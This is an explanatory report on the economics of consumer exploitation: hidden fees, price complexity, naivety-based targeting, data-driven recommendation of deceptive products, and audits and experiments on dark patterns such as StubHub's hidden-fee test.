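Suppose the firm instead makes the product worth 13, and the others copy that. Competition keeps the headline price at 8, so a firm that stays silent about the charge still earns 2. But informed buyers would now pay up to 13, so a firm could earn 3 by exposing the charge. Some firm would therefore expose it and every firm's profit would disappear, so the inventor would pay to keep its improvement off the market.

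A firm may also want its rivals to learn how to exploit customers. With ten firms and a product worth 11, each firm can earn only 0.8 by staying silent about the hidden charge, so one of them exposes it. If one firm invents a way to charge 13 and teaches it to the others, each can earn 1.1 by staying silent, and none gains by exposing the charge. If the inventor kept the method to itself, its rivals would still expose the charge.

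Improvements that rivals can't copy are more attractive because they win customers. But if the product is worth more than it costs, the rivals who lose those customers no longer profit from hiding the charge, so they will expose it. In the market with four firms, the improvement has to be worth more than 2 per consumer to replace the profit the inventor loses when the charge is exposed.

These examples assume that a better product doesn't bring new buyers into the market. If it does, a firm can earn something from an improvement that everyone copies. Heidhues and colleagues find that a firm still earns more from a small increase in the hidden charge than from an equal increase in the product's value, as long as the floor is below the headline price a monopolist would choose.

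They give credit cards as an example. Card companies quickly copied each other's teaser rates and confusing repayment schedules, and many exchanged data through a service called Argus that let them see what their competitors were doing. Hotels, by contrast, can lower their room rates and seem less interested in inventing fees for cancellations or changes. This contrast fits the model, but the economists acknowledge other possible explanations. Resort fees fit the model less well, since they are easy to copy and many hotels charge them anyway.

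The messages that companion apps send when users say goodbye are also easy to copy, though De Freitas and colleagues' audit can't show whether the companies learned the tactic from each other.

### Making prices harder to compare

A bank may charge different fees for dozens of services, and few customers compare them all. *Competition over Agents with Boundedly Rational Expectations* (Spiegler, 2005) models customers who check one service at random, choose the bank with the best terms for it, and then use that bank's other services too. In the model, each service creates a value of 1, which the bank divides between itself and the customer.

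Suppose two banks vary their terms across services, so that the customer's share of a service's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A third bank that offers customers half the value of every service would beat both rivals for a quarter of customers. If it instead gives away half its services and keeps the full value of the rest, it wins every customer who checks a free one, which is half of them. Its profit doubles even though its terms are no better on average.

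With five such rivals, a bank with moderate fees would win only 3% of customers, while one with mixed fees would still win half. More competition makes moderate fees less useful for attracting customers, so banks give some services away and charge a great deal for others.

In Spiegler's model, customers receive half the total value on average, however many banks compete. A bank that gives away a share α of its services attracts customers in proportion to α and earns money on each in proportion to 1 − α. Its profit is therefore proportional to α(1 − α), which is highest when α is one half. With two banks, the customer's share varies evenly between 0 and 1. With six, banks give away about 49% of services and leave customers no more than about a tenth of the value of the rest.

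Extra banks can harm customers who already have a good alternative. Suppose customers could stay with a familiar account that gives them 0.7 of the value. In the model, each bank then gives away half its services and keeps the full value of the rest. A customer who checks one service at each of three banks has an 87.5% chance of finding a free one and switching, but then receives only 0.5 on average, less than the familiar account gives. With six banks, the chance is more than 98%. If banks also choose the quality of each service, competition leads them to spend too much on the services they use to attract customers, and customers bear the whole loss.

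These results depend on how little customers check. If customers know which one service they will use, they can compare that fee and competition works as usual. Checking more services also helps, and an AI agent could check every fee. In a special case with many banks, where customers already have an alternative that gives them the full value, banks keep half the value from customers who check one service at each bank but only a tenth from those who check nine.

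Carlin (2009), in *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets*, also found that firms respond to competition by making their prices more complex. In his model, complicated prices prevent some buyers from learning which firm is cheapest. Suppose a firm has an even chance of undercutting any given rival. Against one rival, it has a one in two chance of being cheapest and winning the informed buyers. Against nine, that chance falls to one in 512, but the firm can still expect about a tenth of the buyers who choose without comparing, so it has more to gain from keeping buyers confused. Carlin uses this to explain why prices of identical financial products can stay above cost, and may even rise, as more firms enter the market.

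### Memory modules on Pricewatch

Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, studied a market where comparing prices should have been easy. Pricewatch was a website that listed computer parts from dozens of small retailers, cheapest first. The economists collected a year of hourly prices for memory modules and obtained sales and cost records from a firm that ran two of the retail sites.

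Pricewatch at first ranked products without counting shipping. Some sellers therefore listed a module for $1 and added $40 for shipping at checkout. Pricewatch then required sellers to offer ground shipping for no more than $11, and later included shipping in the ranking. Sellers also hid advertised prices on their own sites, charged 20% for returns, or preselected upgrades that the buyer had to remove.

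The most common tactic was to advertise a poor module cheaply and then persuade visitors to buy a better one. Ellison and Ellison estimated that raising the advertised price by 1% reduced sales of the cheapest modules by 17% to 33%. Dropping from first to seventh place on Pricewatch reduced a site's sales of its cheapest 128MB module by 83% and of its best one by 51%, even if the better module's price stayed the same.

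The firm sold its cheapest modules at roughly cost and its best ones at a markup of about 25%. Its overall markup was between 8% and 16%, depending on the type of memory. The economists would have expected 4% to 6% based on the sensitivity of demand alone.

They explain part of the difference by who responds to a price cut. When one of the firm's sites was first in the ranking for 256MB memory, 63% of the modules it sold were the cheapest kind, compared with 35% when it was tenth. Cutting the advertised price therefore attracted bargain hunters who were less likely to upgrade, which made further cuts less worthwhile. A price floor has a similar but more abrupt effect. This explanation holds even if every buyer correctly expects the upgrades to be expensive.

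The study supports the claim that obfuscation can survive intense competition. Sellers had good reason to copy it, because a decent module at a fair price would have appeared far down the list. But the evidence doesn't suggest that more sellers made buyers worse off. For about two months, when six or fewer retailers could get one type of module from an unusually cheap supplier, the firm sold its lowest-quality version at about $10 above cost. When it had dozens of competitors, its markup on that version was usually close to zero.

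### When simple prices win customers

Laboratory results on complexity are mixed. In the experiments in *Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets* (2024), a study by the CFPB, a US financial regulator, sellers set either a single price or a price they could split into as many as eight or sixteen parts. When they could use more parts, they asked for higher prices and buyers made more mistakes. But *Does product complexity matter for competition in experimental retail markets?* (2011) reports no significant effect of product complexity on prices, and only some evidence that it led people to buy more. These experiments test whether complexity can hurt buyers, which Spiegler and Carlin assume, but not whether sellers add complexity when they face more rivals.

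Miravete's study of the early US mobile phone industry, *The Doubtful Profitability of Foggy Pricing*, comes closer to such a test. It examined what happened when a second carrier entered markets that had only one. Miravete defined a plan as foggy if another plan, or combination of plans, from the same company was cheaper however much the customer used the phone. After the second carrier entered, companies mostly introduced plans that were not foggy. This counts against the idea that competition always leads to more confusing prices, but two carriers are still very few, and the effect in Spiegler's model grows as more firms enter.

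Carlin's argument works if confused buyers choose an offer without finding the cheapest one. But if they avoid offers they can't understand, a complicated price loses customers. Edwards (2019), in *Pricing and obfuscation with complexity averse consumers*, found that when confused buyers prefer simple offers, firms compete on simplicity as well as price. This makes the market more transparent, so more buyers can compare prices.

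Alexia Gaudeul and Robert Sugden proposed a related mechanism in 2012. Suppose most shops price rice per kilogram, but one prices it per bag, with bags of different sizes. A shopper who finds this confusing can ignore that shop and buy the cheapest rice priced per kilogram. Shops that use the common format have to compete with each other on price, so the shopper tends to get a good deal. If enough shoppers do this, a shop that abandons the common format loses sales.

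Experiments suggest that many people favour offers that are easy to compare. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2011), in *Do Consumers Prefer Offers That Are Easy to Compare?*, gave participants menus of offers, some easier to compare than others. Enough participants, though not all, favoured the comparable offers to make needless complexity unprofitable for firms. Sugden and Zheng (2016), in *Do consumers take advantage of common pricing standards?*, found that participants were more likely to inspect offers that used a common format. Both results weaken the more pessimistic models, since they suggest that a confusing seller can lose business to competitors even if many buyers remain confused.

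However, a common format protects buyers only from the costs it includes. Pricewatch's early rankings made item prices very easy to compare, so sellers moved the cost into shipping.

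## Whether consumers learn faster than algorithms adapt

Most of the models so far assume that the share of naive buyers stays fixed unless somebody educates them. In practice, people also learn on their own, often after paying a hidden charge. Companies learn too, and AI gives them better ways to find out which customers make mistakes and which products' faults will go unnoticed longest.

### Learning as a limit on exploitation

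A lower minimum payment on a flexible loan earns the lender more from each naive borrower, but it also prompts more borrowers to think ahead and take the fixed loan instead. Balzer and Young build their model on this trade-off. Let *x* be the depth of exploitation, *F*(*x*) the share of consumers who find it worth the effort to understand their own behaviour, and *L*(*x*) the value lost by distorting the product to exploit people. A monopolist chooses *x* to maximise

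[1 − *F*(*x*)] × [*x* − *L*(*x*)].

The first bracket is how many consumers the monopolist exploits, and the second is the extra profit from each naive consumer. If nobody could learn, only the second bracket would matter. Because consumers can learn, the monopolist exploits them less but never stops entirely, since a naive consumer always brings in some extra profit.

A betting app can illustrate this, with invented numbers. Naive users open a free account expecting never to bet, then give in to temptation and lose up to $100. Betting is worth nothing to them in the long run, and the company spends 50 cents to collect each dollar they lose. Foreseeing all this takes effort equivalent to losing $20 for 70% of people and $60 for the other 30%. Anyone who foresees it doesn't open an account.

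If the monopolist caps losses at $20, nobody finds learning worthwhile, and the monopolist earns $10 per person. If it raises the cap to $60, it keeps only the 30% who find learning hard. It earns $30 on each of them, or $9 per person overall, so it prefers the $20 cap.

Competing apps can't hold back like this. Each can collect $100 from a naive user at a cost of $50, and competition forces it to offer the remaining $50 as a sign-up bonus. An app that capped losses at $20 could afford a bonus of only $10, and naive users, who expect to pocket the bonus and never bet, would choose the $50 bonus. They then lose $50 on balance, which is enough to make the 70% learn, but not the 30%.

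| Market | Naive user's net loss | Share who stay naive | Average cost per person, including effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, nobody can learn | $100 | 100% | $100 |
| Competition, nobody can learn | $50 | 100% | $50 |
| Monopoly, people can learn | $20 | 100% | $20 |
| Competition, people can learn | $50 | 30% | $29 |

Competition halves the harm to consumers when they cannot learn, but leaves them worse off when they can. When they can learn, the share of naive users falls from 100% to 30% because most people spend $20 of effort defending themselves against a worse product, so the fall alone is not evidence that competition has educated the public. Balzer and Young show that whenever competition lowers consumer welfare in their model, it does so by deepening exploitation, which in turn reduces the number of naive consumers.

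The betting app is an extreme case because the product has no lasting value that competition could pass on to users. With a gym, competition also lowers the price for people who do exercise, and that gain can easily outweigh the extra effort of learning. Balzer and Young therefore expect competition to help more reliably when people underuse something good for them than when they overuse something bad. By that standard, an AI tutor that students pay for but underuse resembles the gym, while a companion app that keeps people talking longer than they intended is closer to the betting app.

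The monopolist's restraint depends on people correctly judging, before they think about a contract, how much they would gain from thinking about it. Balzer and Young acknowledge this tension, but reply that people may know they are prone to such mistakes without having spotted this one, or that the model may be a summary of a longer process of experience and advice. If people underestimate what they stand to lose, though, even a monopolist has less reason to hold back.

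### When teaching consumers backfires

Making it easier to learn can raise the average cost to consumers if a monopolist changes its terms in response. Suppose a financial education programme cuts the effort of understanding the betting app from $20 to $5 for the 70% who already found it fairly easy. To keep those users naive, the monopolist would now have to cap losses at $5 and would earn only $2.50 per person. It earns more by letting them learn and taking $60 from each of the other 30%. The average cost per person rises from $20 to $21.50.

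Suppose the programme also reaches the other 30% and cuts their effort from $60 to $15. Raising the cap to $15 would then earn the monopolist $2.25 per person, so it takes $5 from everybody instead. Balzer and Young prove more generally that education reliably helps if it makes learning easier and does most to shrink the group that finds learning hardest. Even then, a successful programme may look like a failure in surveys, because if exploitation falls far enough, fewer people need to protect themselves and the share of sophisticated consumers can drop.

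Help that arrives after people have chosen, such as a cooling-off period, makes thinking ahead less valuable. If it protects half of those who did not think ahead, it halves that value. The betting monopolist can then raise its cap to $40 without prompting anyone to learn. The average loss is still $20, but it now falls entirely on the half whom the policy does not protect. In one of Balzer and Young's examples, strengthening such a policy harms consumers until it protects about 53% of those who had not learned, and helps them only beyond that point.

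Competing apps would not react in these ways, because competition to offer the biggest bonus determines how much their users lose, regardless of how easily people learn. Education is therefore safer in a competitive market, even though exploitation may be worse there to begin with. These results are theoretical, and Balzer and Young do not estimate how often such policies backfire.

### How far people learn

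Payday loans show that people can learn a good deal from repeated, expensive mistakes. Balzer and Young report that Hunt Allcott and colleagues found in 2022 that only the least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated how much they would borrow in future. The other three quarters predicted it correctly on average. In a laboratory experiment by Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann, participants at first overestimated how much work they would do later, but became more realistic after observing their own behaviour, and applied what they had learned to a related task.

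Borrowers can predict their own borrowing correctly and still do badly, because they may know that they will borrow again and be unable to avoid it. Experience also protects people only after they have lost money, so a lender with a steady flow of new customers will always have some naive ones.

Subscriptions show the opposite pattern. Liran Einav, Ben Klopack and Neale Mahoney found in 2025 that consumers systematically fail to cancel subscriptions they no longer value. They argue that each charge is too small for people to find it worthwhile to keep checking. A 2006 study of gym memberships by Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier suggests that people can overlook larger sums too. Members paid more than $17 per visit when they could have bought passes at $10 a visit, and missed out on average savings of $600.

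Bank customers seem to need reminders about overdraft fees more than explanations of them. *Dynamic Competition in Deceptive Markets* (Johnen, 2019) cites a UK competition authority finding that a quarter of account holders used an unauthorised overdraft each year, which earned banks £1.2 billion. In the United States, asking people about overdrafts in a survey made them significantly less likely to pay overdraft fees. After a Turkish bank sent its customers messages about the fees, they used overdrafts less, even when the message also offered a discount.

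Balzer and Young cite experiments by Benjamin Enke and colleagues in which very large rewards made people think harder but improved their decisions only slightly. Consumers who stand to lose a lot from exploitation may therefore worry and think harder without protecting themselves much better.

The evidence suggests that people learn best from losses that are large, frequent and easy to trace to their cause. A company that could adjust its charges for each customer might keep each person's loss just below the level that would prompt them to investigate. Balzer and Young rule this out by assuming that firms can't tell who learns easily. If the betting monopolist could tell, it would take $20 from each of the 70% and $60 from each of the 30%. Nobody would learn anything, and the monopolist's profit would rise from $10 to $16 per person, while the average loss would rise from $20 to $32.

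### Offers based on who makes mistakes

Economists have long studied companies that charge more to customers who value a product more. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) examines what changes when a company's data predict customers' mistakes rather than how much they value the product.

They consider a bank that provides accounts and overdrafts at no cost to itself. Suppose some customers overdraw more than others because they value the convenience. A monopolist that uses data to identify these customers will drop their overdraft fee to zero and charge them a higher account fee instead. The bank takes more of the benefit, but nobody forgoes a useful overdraft any longer. In a perfectly competitive market, the data would make no difference because overdrafts would already be free.

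Now suppose the heavy users overdraw by mistake, for example because they mistime a bill payment. They don't expect to overdraw, so they won't pay a higher account fee in advance. A bank can profit from them only through the overdraft fee, so a bank that recognises them raises that fee.

This happens even under perfect competition. If half the customers are naive and banks can't tell which, each bank in the example charges $1 for every dollar overdrawn and pays new customers $2 to open an account. The account is then worth $5.50 to a sophisticated customer and $3.50 to a naive one. If every bank can tell them apart, sophisticated customers get free overdrafts but no bonus, so the account is worth $5 to them. Naive customers get a $4 bonus but pay a $2 fee for every dollar overdrawn, so theirs is worth $3. Everyone is 50 cents worse off, and the banks still make no profit. Sophisticated customers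 lose the cross-subsidy from naive ones. Naive customers face a fee so high that they give up all the overdrafts they had planned, and they still lose money on the unplanned ones.

As with other additional prices, more competition doesn't lower the overdraft fee. It changes only the size of the bonus.

However, recognising naive customers is not always harmful. In the hotel example in which 60% of guests are naive, a naive guest pays $108, while a sophisticated guest's total is $98, including $10 worth of effort to avoid the add-ons. If hotels could identify each guest, they would charge naive guests $80 for the room and $20 for add-ons, and offer sophisticated guests a $100 room with the add-ons included. Naive guests would save $8, sophisticated guests would be $2 worse off, and nobody would spend effort avoiding add-ons.

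The effect of better data about who is naive depends on which customers bear the waste that a hidden charge causes. When only sophisticated customers bear it, as in the hotel example, Heidhues and Kőszegi find that perfect information removes the waste, though imperfect information can do harm. When only naive customers bear it, as with worthless rustproofing on a new car, better data leave the total waste unchanged because the dealer offers the same extras anyway. When both groups bear it, better data usually increase the waste.

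Credit belongs in that last group, since lenders push both naive and sophisticated borrowers to borrow too much. A lender that can tell them apart lends even more to naive borrowers and less to sophisticated ones. Each increase in overlending does more harm than the last, so the harm to naive borrowers tends to exceed the benefit to sophisticated ones. Heidhues and Kőszegi show that this targeting lowers total welfare if people save more when their future is uncertain, as most people in the studies they cite do.

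### What one company knows and its rivals do not

Heidhues and Kőszegi assume that all firms have the same information about customers. But a bank sees its own customers' overdrafts, and an AI company sees its own users' conversations, while their rivals do not. Johnen shows that this private information can weaken competition between firms that sell identical products.

Suppose a credit card costs $100 a year to supply, half of all cardholders are naive, and naive holders pay $40 a year in unexpected charges. If no issuer knows who is naive, competition drives the headline price down to $80 and profits to zero. After a year, though, each issuer knows which of its customers paid the $40, so it can offer them renewal at $80 and charge the rest $100.

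A rival has to offer less than $80 to win the profitable naive customers. At $79 it would earn $19 on each naive customer but lose $21 on each sophisticated one, and it can't attract the naive customers alone. At $90 it would attract only sophisticated customers and lose $10 on each. The issuer can therefore keep its naive customers and make $20 on each, or $10 per customer overall. In Johnen's full solution the companies vary their offers unpredictably, but the expected profit is the same.

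If everyone paid attention to the additional price, the rival could cut it to attract only the people who pay it, and the profit would disappear. But naive customers don't notice such a cut, and the rival can't gain much by explaining the charge to them because of the curse of debiasing.

With a share α of naive customers and an additional price *a*, the profit per customer is α(1 − α)*a*. It is highest when half of customers are naive, because sophisticated customers make poaching dangerous for rivals. If *a* is $40, an education campaign that reduced the naive share from 90% to 50% would raise the issuer's profit from $3.60 to $10 per customer. Companies may therefore want to educate some customers, but not too many.

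Johnen finds that issuers may not compete these later profits away by offering new customers bigger discounts in the first year. An issuer that wins no customers in the first year has no profits to protect, so in the second year it will expose the hidden charges to attract business, which ruins everyone's profits. Each issuer therefore wants its rivals to win enough customers that they, too, prefer to keep the charges hidden. With two equal issuers, the first-year price settles at $90 instead of $80. With ten, it falls to about $81, although the $10 profit in the second year stays the same. The ability to expose hidden charges thus keeps prices high in this model, contrary to the traditional hope that it would lower them. The result assumes that issuers settle on the arrangement that is most profitable for them all, and competition might well be tougher in practice.

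Johnen's remedy is to let customers take their usage data to other companies, which the UK's midata scheme and the data portability rules in EU privacy law make easier. If everyone did so, rivals could make separate offers to naive and sophisticated customers, and profits would fall to zero. The hidden charge would stay at its maximum, but naive customers would get all of it back through a lower headline price. If only a few naive customers shared their data, profits could rise, because the remaining customers might be a more even mix of naive and sophisticated.

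Sharing data this way would also give every company the information that makes customers worse off in Heidhues and Kőszegi's bank example. Customers would gain overall only if competition returned more profit to them than the better-targeted charges added in waste.

### Whether companies target mistakes

A company can charge two customers different prices without knowing which one is easier to exploit. A shop may be testing prices at random, and the card issuers in Johnen's model make offers to new customers that vary unpredictably. Evidence of targeting therefore has to link the offer to something about the customer, and evidence that a company targets mistakes has to link the offer to a sign that the customer makes mistakes.

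Credit card offers are a fairly close parallel to AI systems that exploit consumer biases. Antoinette Schoar and Hong Ru found in 2016 that US issuers sent less educated households offers with low introductory rates but higher late fees, over-limit fees and penalty interest. More educated households got offers with higher annual fees, which are easy to see. The late fees were typically in small print on the last page of the letter. Umit Gurun and colleagues found that mortgage lenders directed more expensive loans at less sophisticated groups.

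Both patterns fit the theory, but education is only a rough proxy for naivety. Less educated borrowers may also be riskier to lend to, which could explain some of the higher penalties. The studies also concern characteristics that any company can observe or buy, whereas Johnen's argument is about what a company learns privately from its own customers' behaviour. Casinos use that kind of information when they give guests free rooms and drinks according to how much they bet. When Caesars Entertainment went through bankruptcy in 2015, creditors valued its customer loyalty data at $1 billion. But heavy betting isn't proof of a mistake, and a casino might reward it just as generously if no gambler were making one.

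Heidhues and Kőszegi acknowledged in 2017 that there was limited direct evidence of companies discriminating by naivety. Their argument that companies do so, which Johnen shares, rests mostly on incentives. Naive customers are more profitable than sophisticated ones who look the same when they sign up. A company can therefore find them by looking for its most profitable customers and trying to attract more like them, without a theory of human error. An algorithm trained to maximise profit could do the same without anyone at the company intending to exploit mistakes. These incentives make targeting likely wherever data are plentiful, but they don't show how common it is or how much of today's personalised pricing works this way.

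### Products whose faults appear slowly

A company can also use data to predict which products will fool people longest. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that recommends one product at a time to a user who gradually learns whether it is good. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning they seem good for a while. The paper gives the example of mobile games such as Candy Crush and FarmVille, which attract players with polished graphics and easy early wins, and make money from in-game purchases.

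Suppose a good product is worth $12 a month and a bad one is worth nothing. The user thinks each product has an even chance of being good, and half of the bad ones are glossy. The platform charges what the user expects the product to be worth, which is $6 at first. As the months pass without a problem, the user grows more confident and the platform raises the price.

Before it has data on similar users, the platform has no more information than this user does. It recommends the product that looks most promising, and moves on to the next if that one turns out to be bad. With the data, it can tell which products are glossy. All the glossy products are bad, while each of the others has a two in three chance of being good.

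If the gloss wears off quickly, the platform steers the user away from glossy products, because the user would soon stop paying for them. The data then raise the user's chance of getting a good product from one half to two thirds. If the gloss hardly ever wears off, the platform recommends a glossy product, which can go on earning money, because a product without gloss still has a one in three chance of being exposed as bad. The user then pays for a worthless product at a price that rises from $6 towards $8 a month.

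More data helps users when faults appear quickly but harms them when faults appear slowly. The platform gains in both cases, so its profits can't be used to tell whether users are being helped or harmed.

Offering more products can make the harm worse. In the example, each product has a one in four chance of being glossy, so the chance that at least one is glossy rises from 44% with two products to 94% with ten. When the gloss is long-lasting and the products look about equally promising to the user, the platform will recommend a glossy product whenever it has one. Acemoglu and colleagues call the combination of better data and more products a "double whammy" for consumers.

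Learning gives consumers only limited protection, because what they learn about one product doesn't help them judge the next. Makhdoumi explains in *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers* (Fuqua School of Business) that once a consumer sees through one product, the platform will switch to another. The consumer then has to start learning again, while the platform already knows which of the remaining products are superficially appealing.

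A more general kind of learning would help, because users in the model never ask why the platform is recommending a particular product. If they understood what the platform knew, they could treat any surprising recommendation as a warning, and Acemoglu and colleagues show that the platform might then be unable to use its data against them at all. They think most people don't yet understand what platforms can infer, but leave open whether manipulation would survive once people got used to it. They also assume that the data reveal only which products are glossy, not which of the others are good, but say their main results hold without this assumption.

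The model has only one platform, so it can't show whether rivals would protect the user. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, left that question for future research. The 2024 version suggests encouraging new platforms that can credibly commit to different policies on data and pricing. Credibility matters because users who can't yet tell a glossy product from a good one can't easily tell an honest platform from a manipulative one either. Makhdoumi is less hopeful about competition without such commitments. He says it is unclear whether competition for users' data would restrain manipulation, and that it could make the problem worse because each platform a person joins could exploit the same information.

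## What the record on dark patterns shows

Shoppers can leave a website in seconds, so if competition removes manipulation anywhere, it should do so in online shopping. Researchers and regulators have been counting dark patterns on shopping sites for years. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they would not make if they understood them or could easily decline. Examples include Hopper's preselected tip and a countdown timer that restarts whenever the page reloads.

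### How common dark patterns are

For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues built a program that put products in the cart and tried to reach the checkout on about 11,000 English-language shopping sites. They then examined the text it had collected and found dark patterns on 1,254 sites. The most common were messages about low stock (581 sites), countdown timers (361) and notices about what other shoppers were doing (264). They found deceptive messages on 183 sites.

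These figures are minimums, because the program read only text and could not detect tricks that rely on colour or layout. In a test on 100 product pages, it also reached the checkout just 66 times, which may be one reason it found hidden costs on only five sites.

Alma Economics' *Estimating the Prevalence and Impact of Online Drip Pricing* (2023), a study for the UK government, found far more fees revealed late in the purchase. Drip pricing usually means revealing mandatory fees only after the consumer has begun to buy, but Alma Economics also counted optional extras such as seat reservations. It bought something from each of 525 websites and apps, including shops, airlines and ticket sellers. Nearly half added at least one fee during checkout, not counting delivery.

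Other audits covered different services and practices. Mystery shoppers for the European Commission's *Behavioural study on unfair commercial practices in the digital environment* (2023) visited the sites and apps that EU consumers use most. The Commission reported on only three categories of dark pattern in a separate sweep of online shops. In early 2024, authorities from 26 countries reviewed services that sell subscriptions, and the FTC published the results.

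| Audit | Sample | What counted | Share with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathur and colleagues | About 11,000 shopping sites | 15 types, detected from text | 11% |
| European Commission sweep | 102 shops' apps | Three categories | 26% |
| Alma Economics | 525 UK providers | Fees added during checkout, except delivery | 46% |
| FTC summary of 2024 sweep | 642 subscription sites and apps | "Possible" dark patterns | 76% |
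| European Commission study | Most popular EU sites and apps | Any dark pattern | 97% |

The longer an auditor's list of patterns, the more sites will have at least one, so it would be a mistake to read this table as a trend or a ranking of industries. If each pattern appeared on 5% of sites, independently of the others, an auditor looking for three patterns would find at least one on 14% of sites, and an auditor looking for 15 would find at least one on 54%. The percentages also count a preselected newsletter box the same as a hidden subscription.

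Few audits revisit the same kind of design to see what has changed. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) did so for cookie consent banners, comparing those on 14,000 leading web domains with an earlier list of ten dark patterns. Banners whose only button was for accepting cookies had disappeared, which the researchers attribute to large fines, but nine newer patterns had come into use.

### The StubHub experiment

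An experiment at StubHub, a ticket resale marketplace, measured what a firm gains from a dark pattern, which counts of dark patterns don't show. Since 2013, StubHub had shown buyers the full price upfront. For ten days in August 2015, it kept doing so for half of its visitors and hid its fee from the other half until checkout. The fee was 15% of the ticket price, plus any shipping and handling. Several million people took part, and Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2018) analysed the results in *Price Salience and Product Choice*.

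The visitors who saw the fee late spent about 21% more. They were 14% more likely to buy a ticket, and those who bought spent about 5% more. They also chose better seats, particularly in the first four rows. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28% of the extra revenue to this upgrading. A percentage fee adds more dollars to an expensive ticket than to a cheap one, so hiding the fee makes good seats look like better value. With a 15% fee, a $200 seat costs $115 more than a $100 seat, but the difference looks like $100 until the fee appears.

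The fee seems to have surprised many people. Visitors who couldn't see it at first were 19% more likely to select a ticket, but 45% less likely to complete the purchase at the checkout. Fewer than a quarter went back to look for something cheaper. To compare another ticket, they had to work out its fee themselves or go through the checkout again.

Experience with the site protected buyers only a little. Hiding the fee raised spending by about 22% among new visitors and by 15% among people who had visited StubHub at least ten times before. On 1 September, StubHub began hiding the fee from everyone. Over the next three months, buyers who had already encountered the hidden fee in the experiment spent as much per purchase as those who had not. If they had learned to expect the fee, they should have spent less.

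In an earlier experiment, in 2012, StubHub showed full prices for 33 of 99 soccer matches. Visitors were also less likely to buy tickets to those matches, by about 12%. This result is less certain because there were so few matches, but the experiment's design avoids a weakness of the larger one, in which buyers in one group could take the tickets that buyers in the other group wanted.

The extra spending doesn't measure how much buyers lost, since everyone saw the total before paying. A buyer who would pay at most $110 for a seat might select one listed at $100, then learn that it costs $115. If they pay rather than start again, they spend $115 they wouldn't have spent under honest pricing, but they are only $5 worse off. Someone who upgrades also gets a better seat for at least part of the extra money.

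StubHub's decision matters for the question of competition because the company had already shown full prices for about two years while rivals such as Ticketmaster were free to hide their fees. It stopped when an experiment showed how much it could earn by hiding its own. Hiding fees did not obviously drive people away. Those who bought under hidden fees were 3% less likely to stop using StubHub over the following year, although the difference was not significant among people who had logged in before the experiment.

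Blake and colleagues also looked at Google searches for StubHub's rivals and found no clear fall. They concluded that StubHub had expanded the market rather than just taking customers from other sites. Searches are a crude measure of sales, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest shift, but there is no sign that rivals gained by being more open. Sellers on StubHub also adapted to the change, listing relatively more tickets in the front rows.

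### Who is vulnerable, and who gets angry

StubHub's buyers knew the total when they paid, but other designs can lead people to accept something they never wanted. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered Americans an identity-theft protection service and let them believe they would pay for it themselves. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, a mild set of dark patterns doubled the number who signed up, and an aggressive set roughly quadrupled it.

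The aggressive version also made people angry, but the mild version produced no comparable backlash. A company that worries about its reputation therefore has a reason to avoid the most aggressive designs, but much less reason to avoid mild ones. Customer anger may make exploitation less severe without greatly reducing the number of people exploited.

Some sceptics of regulation reply that people who really care will protect themselves. Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues tested this in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* More than 1,700 participants, chosen to resemble the US adult population, signed up for a realistic but fake video streaming service and made six privacy choices. Half chose as they normally would, and the researchers told the other half to protect their privacy as much as possible.

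Some participants then saw designs that nagged them to reconsider, made important information less prominent, preselected the less private option or required extra clicks to refuse. Several of these designs led people to give up more privacy, even when they had instructions to protect it. The effects appeared in both men and women and across ages, incomes and levels of education. Participants may have tried less hard than they would have to protect something of their own, but the experiment makes it difficult to argue that people share their data simply because they don't care about privacy.

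Who is most vulnerable can also depend on the design. In *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD Recognise and Avoid Dark Patterns on Social Media* (2025), participants had to create an account and choose between a free version and a paid one. Among people without ADHD, the share choosing the free version fell from 97% to 67% when the page used dark patterns. Among people with ADHD, it fell only from 91% to 87%. But when the page encouraged people to fill in optional personal details, those with ADHD were affected more than those without. A company that wanted to exploit both groups would therefore need a different design for each, which personalisation could provide.

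### Dark patterns and market structure

Scholars disagree about whether dark patterns come from too little competition or too much. *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (2024), a literature review, describes one group that blames a few powerful platforms for leaving consumers with no alternative. Another group argues that competition forces firms to exploit consumers' biases, because firms that refuse will lose out to their rivals. The OECD's *Competition and consumer policy in digital markets* finds some truth in both views. Consumers could punish manipulative firms by switching, but they often don't notice the manipulation. If enough firms use it, the result may be a "race to the bottom". A dominant firm can also use it to keep customers from leaving.

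Direct evidence is limited. Mathur and colleagues found that popular shopping sites were more likely than obscure ones to use dark patterns. When they ranked the sites by popularity, the correlation was 0.62, though this probably describes groups of sites rather than individual ones. This finding counts against the idea that shoppers abandon manipulative sites in large numbers. But popularity isn't the same as market power, and the correlation doesn't establish whether dark patterns help sites grow or large sites use them more because they have more money to test which messages sell.

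Small sites can get dark patterns ready-made. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 companies that supplied them to online shops, and two of these suppliers openly advertised deceptive messages. A tactic this easy to copy may spread to every site without giving any firm a lasting advantage, as in Heidhues and colleagues' model of exploitative innovation.

In Alma Economics' survey, only 15% of retailers added fees during checkout, compared with 72% of transport and communication companies. Competition might explain the gap, since shoppers can easily buy the same toaster elsewhere. But the most harmful kinds of fee were also more common for things people buy rarely, such as flights and concert tickets, so customers may have had less chance to learn about the fees.

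Companies selling the same product often charged the same kinds of mandatory fee, perhaps because they copied their rivals or because they had similar costs. More fees did not necessarily mean a higher final price. Competition may therefore have pushed down headline prices to compensate, as the "safety in markets" result predicts, although Alma Economics could not adjust for differences in quality.

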